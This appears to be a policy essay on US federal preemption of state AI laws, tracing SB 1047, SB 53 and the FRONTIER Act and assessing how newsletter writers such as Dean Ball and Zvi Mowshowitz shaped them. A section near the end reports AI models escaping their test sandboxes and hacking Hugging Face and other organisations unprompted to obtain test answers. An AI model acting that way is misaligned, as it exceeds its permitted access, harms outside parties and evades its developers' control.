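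If all 47 Senate Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans for a majority. By the last weekend, 16 Republican governors had written to ask for its removal, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the whole bill over it, and Steve Bannon was campaigning against it on his show. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the moratorium. According to Ball, so did Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's law.

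The lopsided total is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Mowshowitz first thought that Cruz and his allies had abandoned the moratorium once they could see it was lost. After publishing, he corrected his account to include an explanation from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said the losing side used the vote to save face. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had promoted, and Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, was opposing all amendments on principle. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* also describes an abrupt collapse after the compromise failed to gain support. The vote shows that the moratorium had lost its majority, but a bill with a different trade might have done much better.

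Catastrophic risk played almost no part in the public argument. Opposition came from people worried about large technology companies, children, copyright and bias against conservatives. Mowshowitz was glad the moratorium failed but called the debate "a terrible bit of discourse" because nobody had offered a plan for governing AI. He also argued that Congress did not have to act before the states did, since the moratorium would have suspended laws already in force. Congress could wait until a state law caused real trouble, or until it had a federal rule ready, and override the state law then. This argument also applied to any later attempt at preemption.

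Supporters could answer this with an argument Ball had made in February 2025. He expected preemption to become harder as more states passed laws, because their members of Congress would not want to take power away from their own states. Waiting also burdens companies, which must comply with state laws in the meantime. Ng made a version of that argument in a letter in his newsletter, *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), where he regretted the vote and predicted a "shifting patchwork" of laws that would hamper innovation.

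### Ball's draft statute

In the autumn of 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball published *Be It Enacted* in Hyperdimensional, together with the text of a federal bill. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety practices and, in exchange, bar states from regulating certain subjects for three years. Ball admitted that he doubted preemption's political prospects, and that its supporters were "seeking the destination without the travel" because nobody agreed on what the federal rules should be.

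Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, sets out two disclosure duties:

- A company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years would publish a safety and security framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training or releasing a model.
- A company whose language model had 25 million monthly users and might foreseeably attract children, or was designed mainly for them, would publish a "model spec", a document describing how the model is meant to behave. An annex would explain how the company protected minors.

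The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce both. Ball relied on ordinary common-law negligence to compensate people for harm, and told readers that he had changed his mind about it. In 2024 he had warned that SB 1047 would expose open-source developers to lawsuits. His draft dealt with that worry lightly. It told courts to consider how a developer had distributed a model and who controlled it when the harm occurred, but created no presumption either way.

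Parts of his framework rule were stricter than California's SB 53. It would count the theft of unreleased model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury. His definition of catastrophic risk included any large cyberattack, while SB 53 includes only those in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight. His draft was weaker in other respects. Unlike SB 53, it would not require developers to follow their own frameworks, though the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception. It also had no protection for whistleblowers.

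For three years, states could not adopt or enforce laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The restriction applied only to laws on how developers built, tested or released models, and states could still regulate anyone who deployed or used AI. It is unclear whether "new" covered SB 53, which was already law. Ball wrote in the newsletter that states could not *enact* such laws during the period, which suggests that SB 53 would have survived, but the statute's wording, "adopt or enforce", could have suspended it.

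Ball partly met Mowshowitz's objection to a moratorium without a federal standard. His bill included federal rules on frontier safety and on models that children use, but none on pricing or discrimination, where it would simply have stopped states from regulating developers. One commenter on the post liked the way it separated safety frameworks from model specs. Ball cited an objection from Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, that preemption works best where there is clear consensus on the right rules, and agreed that there was none for AI. He thought the technology's newness was a reason to hold back the states. Someone who expected serious harm within three years could see it as a reason to let them act.

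### The defence bill and the executive order

On 20 November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Four days later, Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that the text was still not public. He argued that Congress could not divide authority over AI between the federal government and the states "in a single stroke". This attempt also failed when Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

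Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its main provisions. Trump told the Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered a review of state laws to identify the worst ones. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to BEAD money that does not pay for building networks.

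An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot cancel a state law. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or an agency rule authorised by Congress can override state law. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote that the President had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In Hyperdimensional, Ball wished the administration well but wrote that there were "firm limitations" on what it could do alone. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, by Thierer and Logan Kolas, said the administration could not handle the problem unilaterally. Butler opposed the administration's attempts to override state laws, while Ball, Thierer and Kolas wanted Congress to override many of them, so their agreement is good evidence that the order was no substitute for an act of Congress.

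By itself, the order could produce lawsuits and financial pressure. A state can keep enforcing its law while the Justice Department sues, unless a judge orders it to stop. Whether the Department of Commerce can withhold broadband money depends on how much discretion Congress gave it when creating the programme, and states could challenge a decision to withhold the money.

The administration also tried to preempt state AI laws through the FTC. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement declaring laws like Colorado's "impliedly preempted" where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Policy statements are not binding, so a judge would have to decide whether a conflict existed and could ignore the FTC's view. Colorado had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on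 the challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

### How real was the patchwork?

Supporters of preemption usually began with the number of state bills. Thierer wrote in 2025 that more than 1,000 measures threatened innovators with "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made the most exact count, with 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

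Ball found the number much less meaningful. He wrote in January 2026 that the "vast majority" of the 2025 bills were harmless. Many set up committees to study AI or made people liable for distributing AI-generated child pornography. He thought few of the bills placed new rules on developing or using AI, but gave no figure.

A rough estimate supports him. Thierer and Kolas counted more than 50 proposals on algorithmic pricing in 2025, and Ball had listed ten states considering Colorado-style bills. That is about 60 bills, or 5 percent of the total. Chatbot bills, frontier bills and others would raise the figure, but even if it tripled, more than four-fifths of the bills would have placed no significant burden on anyone in the industry. The share that would have burdened developers is even smaller, because pricing bills mostly regulate shops and landlords. According to Ball, every Colorado-style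 bill introduced in 2025 failed.

Even a few laws can make a patchwork if they conflict. Ball described three ways state law tends to develop. States may converge on a common text, the strictest state may set the rule for everyone, or the laws may differ too much to reconcile. States have so far converged on frontier AI, with New York rewriting the RAISE Act on California's model. The two laws still differ on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, so the deadlines don't conflict, though the difference adds to the compliance burden.

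The case for preemption is stronger for chatbot laws. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Thierer and Kolas found separate patchworks of state laws for chatbots and for pricing, with different definitions in each state.

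CCIA's estimate of the cost is much weaker evidence. Its chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That revenue figure depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

Ball thought the situation had changed by 2026. Two weeks into the year, he could no longer cover all the substantive bills himself, so he discussed examples by theme. He called for broad preemption and claimed that his own proposal would have preempted "almost literally every law" he had described.

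Ball's draft does not support that claim. Only two of the 17 bills he named were mainly about how developers build models: the Tennessee felony bill and a New York bill that would have made developers list the sources of their training data. Three discrimination bills would probably have lost whatever duties they placed on developers. One bill was about the environmental effects of data centres. Most of the others regulated people who use or deploy AI, such as insurers, newspapers and schools, and his draft expressly left such laws to the states. *Be It Enacted* had given schools as an example of something states could go on regulating. Readers who trusted the January post would have thought the draft did far more than it did, when it would have left most of the patchwork he complained about in place.

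### The position in December 2026

The White House asked Congress on 20 March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An article in Just Security criticised the proposal for borrowing phrases such as "undue burden" that have no established meaning in preemption law, leaving it unclear which state laws would be displaced.

The House bill that got furthest began as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft as one of a growing number of AI frameworks in Congress. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It would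 apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

The FRONTIER Act is much closer to Ball's draft than to the moratorium of 2025. It has the same three-year limit as Ball's draft, nearly the same operative phrase, and similar protection for general laws and for rules on people who deploy or use AI. It differs in the subjects it covers, leaving out pricing, discrimination and mental health, and keeping state laws that protect minors. It would largely replace the state rules it blocks with federal ones, which addresses the complaint Mowshowitz and Blackburn both made about the moratorium.

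The November 2026 elections changed the negotiations by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would replace the preemption clause with "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

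The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters more to companies than the length of the preemption. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, a ceiling would eliminate New York's 72-hour deadline. A floor would leave that deadline in place, and companies would work to it, as they would without a federal law. A floor therefore protects people in states that have done little, but does not give the industry the single rulebook it has been asking for.

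Some state Republicans want states to keep the power to regulate AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year preemption, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce his own bill requiring safety protocols and incident reports. The National Governors Association took a similar position on dividing responsibilities, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

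The newsletter writers' stated positions leave some room for a deal. Ball wants broad preemption that stops short of a complete ban, and has accepted federal transparency rules in exchange. Thierer and Kolas think that federal officials with security clearances should handle frontier safety and that existing law can deal with most of the rest. In 2025, Mowshowitz objected to overriding state laws with nothing ready to replace them.

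Trahan has not published the full text of her revision, and a floor is hard to write because neither state's law is stricter on every point. New York's has the shorter reporting deadline and higher fines, but only California's protects whistleblowers. A court comparing whole laws could not easily decide which was more protective. If it compared them provision by provision, developers would have to follow the strictest rule on each subject.

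## How newsletter analysis reached officials

The FRONTIER Act and Ball's draft statute are one of the closest matches in the dispute between a bill and a newsletter writer's text, but nobody has shown that Obernolte or Trahan drew on his draft. Both texts use the phrase "new substantive obligations", but this is weak evidence because lawyers often use "substantive" in this way and the House moratorium of 2025 had also used the word.

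The best evidence of influence would be an official naming a post as a reason for acting. A bill or veto message that repeats a post's wording or figures is also good evidence, though two people can arrive at the same phrase independently. A writer's own claim to have changed a decision is weaker, because writers want to believe they have influence and seldom see how officials decide. The weakest evidence is a decision that soon follows a post, because something else may have prompted both.

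The June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Representative Zoe Lofgren's August letters on SB 1047 and Newsom's veto message do not cite any post by Ball or Mowshowitz. Wiener came closest in his open letter of May 2024, which mentioned social media posts but named none. The committee's staff were willing to cite informal sources, and their footnotes include a tweet about GPT-4's leaked specifications and an investment firm's blog post about Llama 3. But when they explained why they were changing a clause, they quoted the California Chamber of Commerce. Formal letters from trade groups probably counted for more with them than newsletters did.

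### Larger audiences

Marginal Revolution gave Ball many new readers in April 2024. The only evidence linking his email there to the uproar that followed is the timing, and Howard's critique came out at about the same time.

In August, Ball wrote *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* for Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication. He claimed that almost everyone concerned, apart from effective altruists, had opposed the bill for months. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI risk. Ball was wrong about the bill's support. In April, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had recorded the backing of "a host of tech companies and labor organizations".

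Ball reached a different audience through Lawfare, which covers law and national security. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that much of the debate had taken place on Twitter and Substack, and that conventional media came in "much later in the process". Frazier, a law professor who also took part, had earlier interviewed Wiener, the bill's author, for the podcast and raised the critics' complaint that its standards were vague. By Frazier's account, Wiener was "pretty insistent" that the bill's language was not ambiguous.

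According to the *Biography* on his website, Ball also wrote for outlets including the Financial Times, The Hill and Understanding AI, the newsletter of Timothy B. Lee, with whom he hosts a podcast. Ball's article in the Orange County Register spread furthest because Chamber of Progress reprinted its wastewater example.

### Trade groups and testimony

Ball's wastewater example, one of his least accurate arguments, therefore passed from a newsletter to a newspaper and then to a trade association that lobbied legislators. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* records that the group raised its concerns at hearings in both houses, but not whether its lobbyists used the example there.

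The opponents' formal letters relied on other authorities. R Street, TechFreedom and six other groups asked Newsom for a veto in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), citing a letter from members of Congress. They also quoted a study's conclusion that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. That conclusion has little bearing on the harm they were discussing in the same paragraph, people misusing models to build weapons.

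Newsletters also drew on officials' arguments. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau quoted Lofgren's objections to the August text and referred readers to Ball for a list of the changes. He also wrote, incorrectly, that the legislature had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models. The Board had been in the bill alongside the Division since June.

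Thierer's "learning period" has the best-documented path from a think tank's website to Congress, because he sent it to a House working group himself, forty days before the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ten-year moratorium. The committee therefore had his idea before the vote, but the drafters may not have worked from it, and they left out his exceptions.

### The conversations behind SB 1047

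The supporters' best-documented route began before any newsletter had written about the bill. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that someone had asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to State Senator Wiener. A few months later, she heard that Wiener had taken it to heart and was thinking about how to help. The story is second-hand at best, since she heard about his reaction from someone else. Alexander also quoted the New York Times, which traced the idea to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco where Wiener had met researchers, entrepreneurs and activists. Both accounts can be true, and Alexander did not claim that the conversation was the main cause.

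Alexander credited the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail. The Center for AI Safety brought Hendrycks and, he supposed, technical expertise. Economic Security California Action wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared and came up with CalCompute. He wrote that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" and the two groups' wish lists became one bill. Encode Justice, founded by teenagers, brought a youth movement and later recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

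Ball gave a less kind account in Pirate Wires, writing that the Center had drafted the bill "in all but name". He quoted Calvin, who said the Center had set up its lobbying arm after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". The quotation shows that Wiener sought the Center out, but not who wrote the clauses. Alexander, who was on the other side, largely supports Ball's account of the safety provisions, though not of CalCompute. Such drafting was not improper, since sponsors in Sacramento often supply text for bills.

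Ball's argument about money is weaker. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given nearly $10 million to the Center and $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. Those grants may explain how Wiener came to know people in the movement, but they are poor evidence of why he wanted to regulate AI.

### Who used Mowshowitz's guides

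Mowshowitz's readers included people who explain bills to others. Alexander and MultiState both passed on his analysis. Rozenshtein recommended his post on the veto message to Lawfare's listeners, though he doubted that the two of them agreed on AI safety generally.

His work also led to at least one recorded contact with Wiener's staff, who explained the shutdown clause to Asterisk, so the public could read an official's explanation in the guide. The main evidence that he influenced the bill itself is the 25 percent rule.

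### Ball in the White House

Ball is the only newsletter writer in this dispute known to have later helped write federal policy. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported his appointment as a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He joined in mid-April 2025 and announced on 11 August that he had stepped down, according to a later MeriTalk report. He then returned to the Foundation for American Innovation.

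His main work in those four months was America's AI Action Plan, the administration's programme for innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. WBUR's *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) introduced him as its "primary author". His own website calls him the "primary staff drafter", which is probably more accurate, since senior officials had to approve the text. The House Science Committee (2026) noted that his office led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments. He also advised the National Science Foundation on AI and co-chaired several interagency groups.

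The plan advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, which fits Ball's view that states were regulating too much. Trump's other advisers shared that view, so this advice is weak evidence of Ball's influence. Ball was in the White House when the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws and the Senate removed it, but none of these accounts describes him as involved in either decision.

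It is less clear that Ball's newsletter got him his White House job. Publicity for Tethics & Chill's online talk *After America's AI Action Plan* claimed that he "essentially wrote his way into the White House", but that was promotional copy, and he also had credentials from his positions at Hoover and Mercatus. Government service certainly gave his later writing more authority. Three days after he announced his departure, Lawfare released *Navigating AI Policy* (Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast episode about what he had learned in government. He did not become a spokesman for the administration, and in April 2026 he told WBUR listeners that its treatment of technology companies threatened the country.

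In January 2026 Ball announced a $7,500-a-year "institutional" subscription in Hyperdimensional, which includes a private one-hour meeting with him each quarter. The weekly articles stayed free, but companies could pay for his time while he wrote about bills that might bind them. Mowshowitz does consulting and accepts commissioned posts, which raises the same question of whether clients influence the writing. There is no evidence that a client changed what either man wrote, but readers cannot check this for Ball because his announcement named no subscribers.

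Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported in June 2026 that Ball would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead Strategic Futures, a new team meant to help the company's leadership "shape frontier AI policy". OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied for changes to SB 53. Any influence Ball has had on legislation since joining is hard to separate from his employer's.

### Grading the cases

| Case | Best evidence of influence | What weakens it |
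|---|---|---|
| Ball and the AI Action Plan | He drafted it | Only a promoter's remark credits the newsletter with his appointment |
| Mowshowitz and the 25 percent rule | The bill repeated his figure, and he claimed credit | Open-source developers had also asked for a limit |
| Ball's draft statute and the FRONTIER Act | The bill repeats a phrase and the three-year limit | The phrase is ordinary legal language |
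| Ball and Cruz's letter to the Future of Privacy Forum | A senator repeated a claim Ball had made about the Texas bill | R Street was campaigning against the Forum too |
| Ball and the end of the Frontier Model Division | Another writer, Mowshowitz, gave him part of the credit | Anthropic asked Sacramento for it directly |
| The conversation in Wiener's office | Alexander's second-hand account | The salons and the sponsors |
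| Thierer and the House moratorium | Timing and a shared idea, which he had sent to the House | The drafters dropped his exceptions |
| Ball and the veto message | Timing and some shared arguments | Many others had made the same arguments |
| The Marginal Revolution email and the spring uproar | Timing | Howard's critique |

No newsletter post on SB 1047 meets the highest standard, but Fei-Fei Li's op-ed in Fortune magazine does. According to a report Alexander quoted, members of Congress cited the op-ed in their letter, and Pelosi cited it in her statement against the bill. Pelosi called Li one of the leading AI thinkers in the world.

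### Rival channels

Companies could write to legislators directly, and Wiener publicly credited Anthropic with many of the August amendments. Ball told Lawfare that Anthropic's letter was one of the pivotal moments, and that until the very end many critics had felt they were "just repeating ourselves". His account is good evidence of the letter's influence because he had more reason than most to credit the critics. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also wrote to Wiener, on 2 August, but there is no comparable statement about what its letter achieved. Frazier was uneasy that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had so much say over the bill.

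Members of Congress seldom comment on state bills, and GovTech called the House Democrats' request for a veto "an admittedly unusual move". Lofgren had first written to Wiener on 7 August, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published. She objected that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist, though the legislature had dropped that requirement in June. Ball had made much the same complaint in February. Lofgren or her staff may have picked up the objection from Ball or one of his readers, or they may have worked from an old version of the bill.

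In her footnotes, Lofgren cited an academic paper by Sayash Kapoor and others for the claim that there was little evidence of catastrophic harm from advanced models. Kapoor also writes the newsletter Normal Tech with Narayanan, but Lofgren cited his academic work. In a second letter, on 19 August, she and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote that they had relied "in no small part" on consultations with the Science Committee's expert staff. Those staff spoke regularly to people in universities, industry and civil society, so newsletter analysis could still have reached her through them.

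The bill's supporters included well-known scientists. On the day of Lofgren's first letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Four days later, the supporters disputed several of Lofgren's claims in a reply on their website, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

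Actors and unions also failed to prevent the veto. According to Alexander, SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. He thought the union would have supported almost any bill against AI. A later open letter from people in the entertainment industry dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. Ball thought many of the actors simply disliked AI.

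Donors are the hardest channel to assess. Alexander reported that Ron Conway had given $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall and had helped to rally the technology industry behind it. He named the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as influential opponents with similar ties. But a governor who acted on a donor's wishes would not say so, and no donor would publish their conversations. A scale that gives more weight to public documents will therefore tend to understate the influence of donors and overstate that of professional writers.

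These channels overlapped in the argument about open models. Ball had warned since February that developers would stop publishing their weights. By August, Li, Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz were warning that the bill would hold back innovation, and Li and Lofgren stressed the danger to open source. Li had also founded a billion-dollar company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, so her op-ed cannot be treated as fully independent of the investors' campaign. When Newsom spoke at Dreamforce in September of a chilling effect on the open-source community, he could have gotten the idea from any of them.

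## How the writers' predictions turned out

Ball and Mowshowitz also made predictions, some about AI and some about what legislators would do next. By December 2026, several could be checked against events. Others depended on SB 1047 becoming law and can't be checked because the bill was vetoed.

| Date | Claim | Test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Ball: models that commit crimes on their own are "the stuff of science fiction" | Has a model done it? | Wrong about break-ins; no known case of escaping weights |
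| August 2024 | Ball: the required safety standards "simply do not exist" | Is there an agreed standard now? | Right, and still largely true |
| April and August 2024 | Ball: the bill would stifle open models at the frontier | Publication of open models under the law | Not testable |
| February 2025 | Ball: AI will be the most heavily regulated technology of its kind "within a year or two" | State and federal rules up to February 2027 | The state laws he expected failed; the ranking itself is arguable |
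| August 2024 | Mowshowitz: "the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" | SB 53 | Depends on what the reader wants from a bill |
| Autumn 2024 | Mowshowitz and Hammond: opponents will regret the veto, because worse laws will follow | The next round of laws | Wrong about California, partly right about Washington |
| August 2024 | Mowshowitz: 10^26 operations will cost under $100 million by January 2027 | Cloud computing prices | Probably right; the effect on the bill is not testable |

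### Models that break the law by themselves

In his April 2024 email to Marginal Revolution, Ball mocked SB 1047 for mentioning models that "autonomously engage in illegal activity" and model weights that "escape" from data centres. He gave no date for either, but his point was that legislators did not need to plan for them.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI later let researchers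 from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, study the incident, and Platformer reported on their 91-page account of how a swarm of agents coordinated the attack.

Other cases followed. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two more from May and June, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

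Some experts objected to how the press described the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, thought "rogue" and "loss of human control" were misleading terms for a system pursuing a task its developer had given it. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that the attack had no human in the loop, was unintended and caused real harm. These views can both be right. The clause Ball mocked covered a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime "if committed by a human", whether or not the model had rebelled. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have broken the main federal law against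 hacking.

Ball's remark holds up better on two details. He was writing about crimes that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, and KQED's account does not estimate the damage. The account also describes models acting over a network, with no sign that their weights left a data centre.

By then Ball had already changed his mind about part of this. In a June 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that cyber and biological risks were "clearly not fake anymore". He also said that models with frightening hacking abilities had arrived about when he expected, and that he had publicly predicted much of it. This fits the 2024 email only if skill at hacking is a separate matter from hacking without being asked, and he did seem to separate them. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence (AI far more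 capable than people) within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but did not regard rogue AI as the main concern.

### Standards that did not exist

In August 2024, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that SB 1047 required safety standards nobody had written. He was right, and his complaint was still largely true two years later. SB 53 avoids the problem by letting each company write its own framework. In June 2026, Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that it would be great to have expert bodies that could probe a model's weaknesses and certify that its developer followed best practice. By then, Illinois had passed a bill requiring audits, and Connecticut and Virginia had authorised studies or pilot programmes for such bodies. These measures provide people to apply safety standards, but the standards still need to be written.

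He had also expected the lack of standards to produce "more unpredictable rule by bureaucratic fiat". Nobody can say whether California would have ruled that way, but the federal government came close without any new statute. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public. Ball said the government gave about 90 minutes' notice. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, on an earlier White House intervention over Anthropic's Mythos model, found that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for when to do so. Ball called the arrangement "informal, highly improvised".

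Ball had treated the lack of standards as a reason not to legislate, but in 2026 officials acted without them, which weakens his argument. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have had to persuade a court before taking a model off the market.

### Open models at the frontier

In April 2024, Ball wrote that the bill could make it "nearly impossible" to publish open models at the current frontier. In August he changed this forecast, specifying that he meant "the frontiers of the future", not today's. The later version is more defensible, since almost no open model of 2024 would have met the bill's thresholds. The bill was vetoed, so neither version can be tested.

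In June 2026 Ball described himself as a "spiritual supporter" of open source, but thought that "the economics and the national security realities are pretty rough". He agreed with the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models would do well in the long run but were entering a period of "distinct lag", with worsening economics. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its critics would probably have blamed the bill for that lag. The lag began without the bill, though the bill might have made it longer.

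Ball volunteered that one of his forecasts had failed. In 2025 he predicted that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, would stop publishing its best model by the end of March 2026 because the Chinese government would have become alarmed about catastrophic risks. DeepSeek went on publishing, and Ball said the Chinese state seemed more worried about jobs. He still expected the change eventually.

The dispute resumed in almost the same form over the FRONTIER Act. In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* described an early critic of the Act who had asked an AI model whether the bill would kill open source. The critic was told that it would not, though a regulator could move the thresholds, and concluded that the bill was awful. "We are doomed to the same discussions eternally," Mowshowitz wrote. He argued that no bill can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risk.

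### The most heavily regulated technology

*The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, February 2025) predicted that, "absent some kind of major course correction", AI would "within a year or two" be "the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history". The two years end in February 2027.

His reasoning depended on Colorado-style discrimination bills passing in about a dozen states. In January 2026 he reported in Hyperdimensional that they had failed everywhere in 2025, but he did not revisit the forecast. Colorado later replaced its law before it took effect. His forecast of bad laws is hard to prove wrong because he had allowed for legislators correcting course, and these outcomes could count as that correction.

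Platformer also noted in August 2026 "how lightly AI companies are regulated" in the United States, since OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. LAist's *Big Tech got regulated, but just barely* found that the AI rules California enacted in 2025 were often watered down.

Yet a modest number of rules could make AI the most regulated technology of its kind, because software, as Ball wrote in 2024, grew up under "more-or-less permissionless innovation". By June 2026 he counted hundreds of state laws on deepfakes and other synthetic media. He also criticised an Illinois law that reserves mental health services for humans, which he thought could make it illegal for a chatbot to help a user who says they are sad. The federal government had meanwhile pulled a general-purpose model from public use, and Rozenshtein argued that export controls were working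 as a de facto kill switch. Ball's ranking may therefore prove right, though for reasons he did not give.

He had underestimated Colorado's discrimination law a year before he overestimated how far it would spread. In Hyperdimensional (2024), a review of his first year of writing, he admitted that he had once considered model-based AI rules bad and application-based rules good. He called this view "naive", retracted his praise of Connecticut's discrimination bill and conceded that he had come late to Colorado's.

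### Did Ball update his views?

Ball made his best-known commitment in August 2024, when he wrote "you can bet I'll update my views" if new evidence showed that AI was becoming dangerous enough to justify something like SB 1047.

The review Ball published that December was mostly about his own conduct. He thought he had treated the AI safety movement as an enemy and contributed to an unhealthy partisan divide over the bill. He asked whether a less adversarial approach might have changed the outcome and answered "probably not", because his influence was small. He also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had cited Ball's posts as an influence on Amodei's view of SB 1047. If so, Ball may have had more effect on the August amendments than the public letters show. He stood by his opposition to the bill "in every way", and did not mention the felony claim or the phishing email.

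His views on policy changed later, most clearly on audits. In August 2024 he wrote that regulating a market for AI audits was "surely a task best left to the federal government". In June 2026 he counted the Illinois audit requirement among several "substantial wins" for ideas he had been developing since the veto. He called the state laws on frontier AI "very well sculpted" and complained that supporters of preemption spent too much energy attacking them. By then he had accepted that the risks were real and favored remedies closer to parts of SB 1047, though he still wanted Congress to act.

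He said all this before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He was working for OpenAI by the time of the disclosure, so readers will have to consider that when reading anything he writes about the incident, although he says he is still free to publish his own views.

### The best light-touch bill

In August 2024 Mowshowitz ended his guide by calling SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". This prediction has no end date, so it can be refuted but not confirmed, and SB 53 is the obvious candidate to refute it. SB 53 is lighter because it requires no audits and puts most of its duties on the largest companies. It also achieves much of what Mowshowitz had called the main effect of SB 1047, making developers publish their safety plans and follow them. A reader who mostly feared liability would prefer SB 53.

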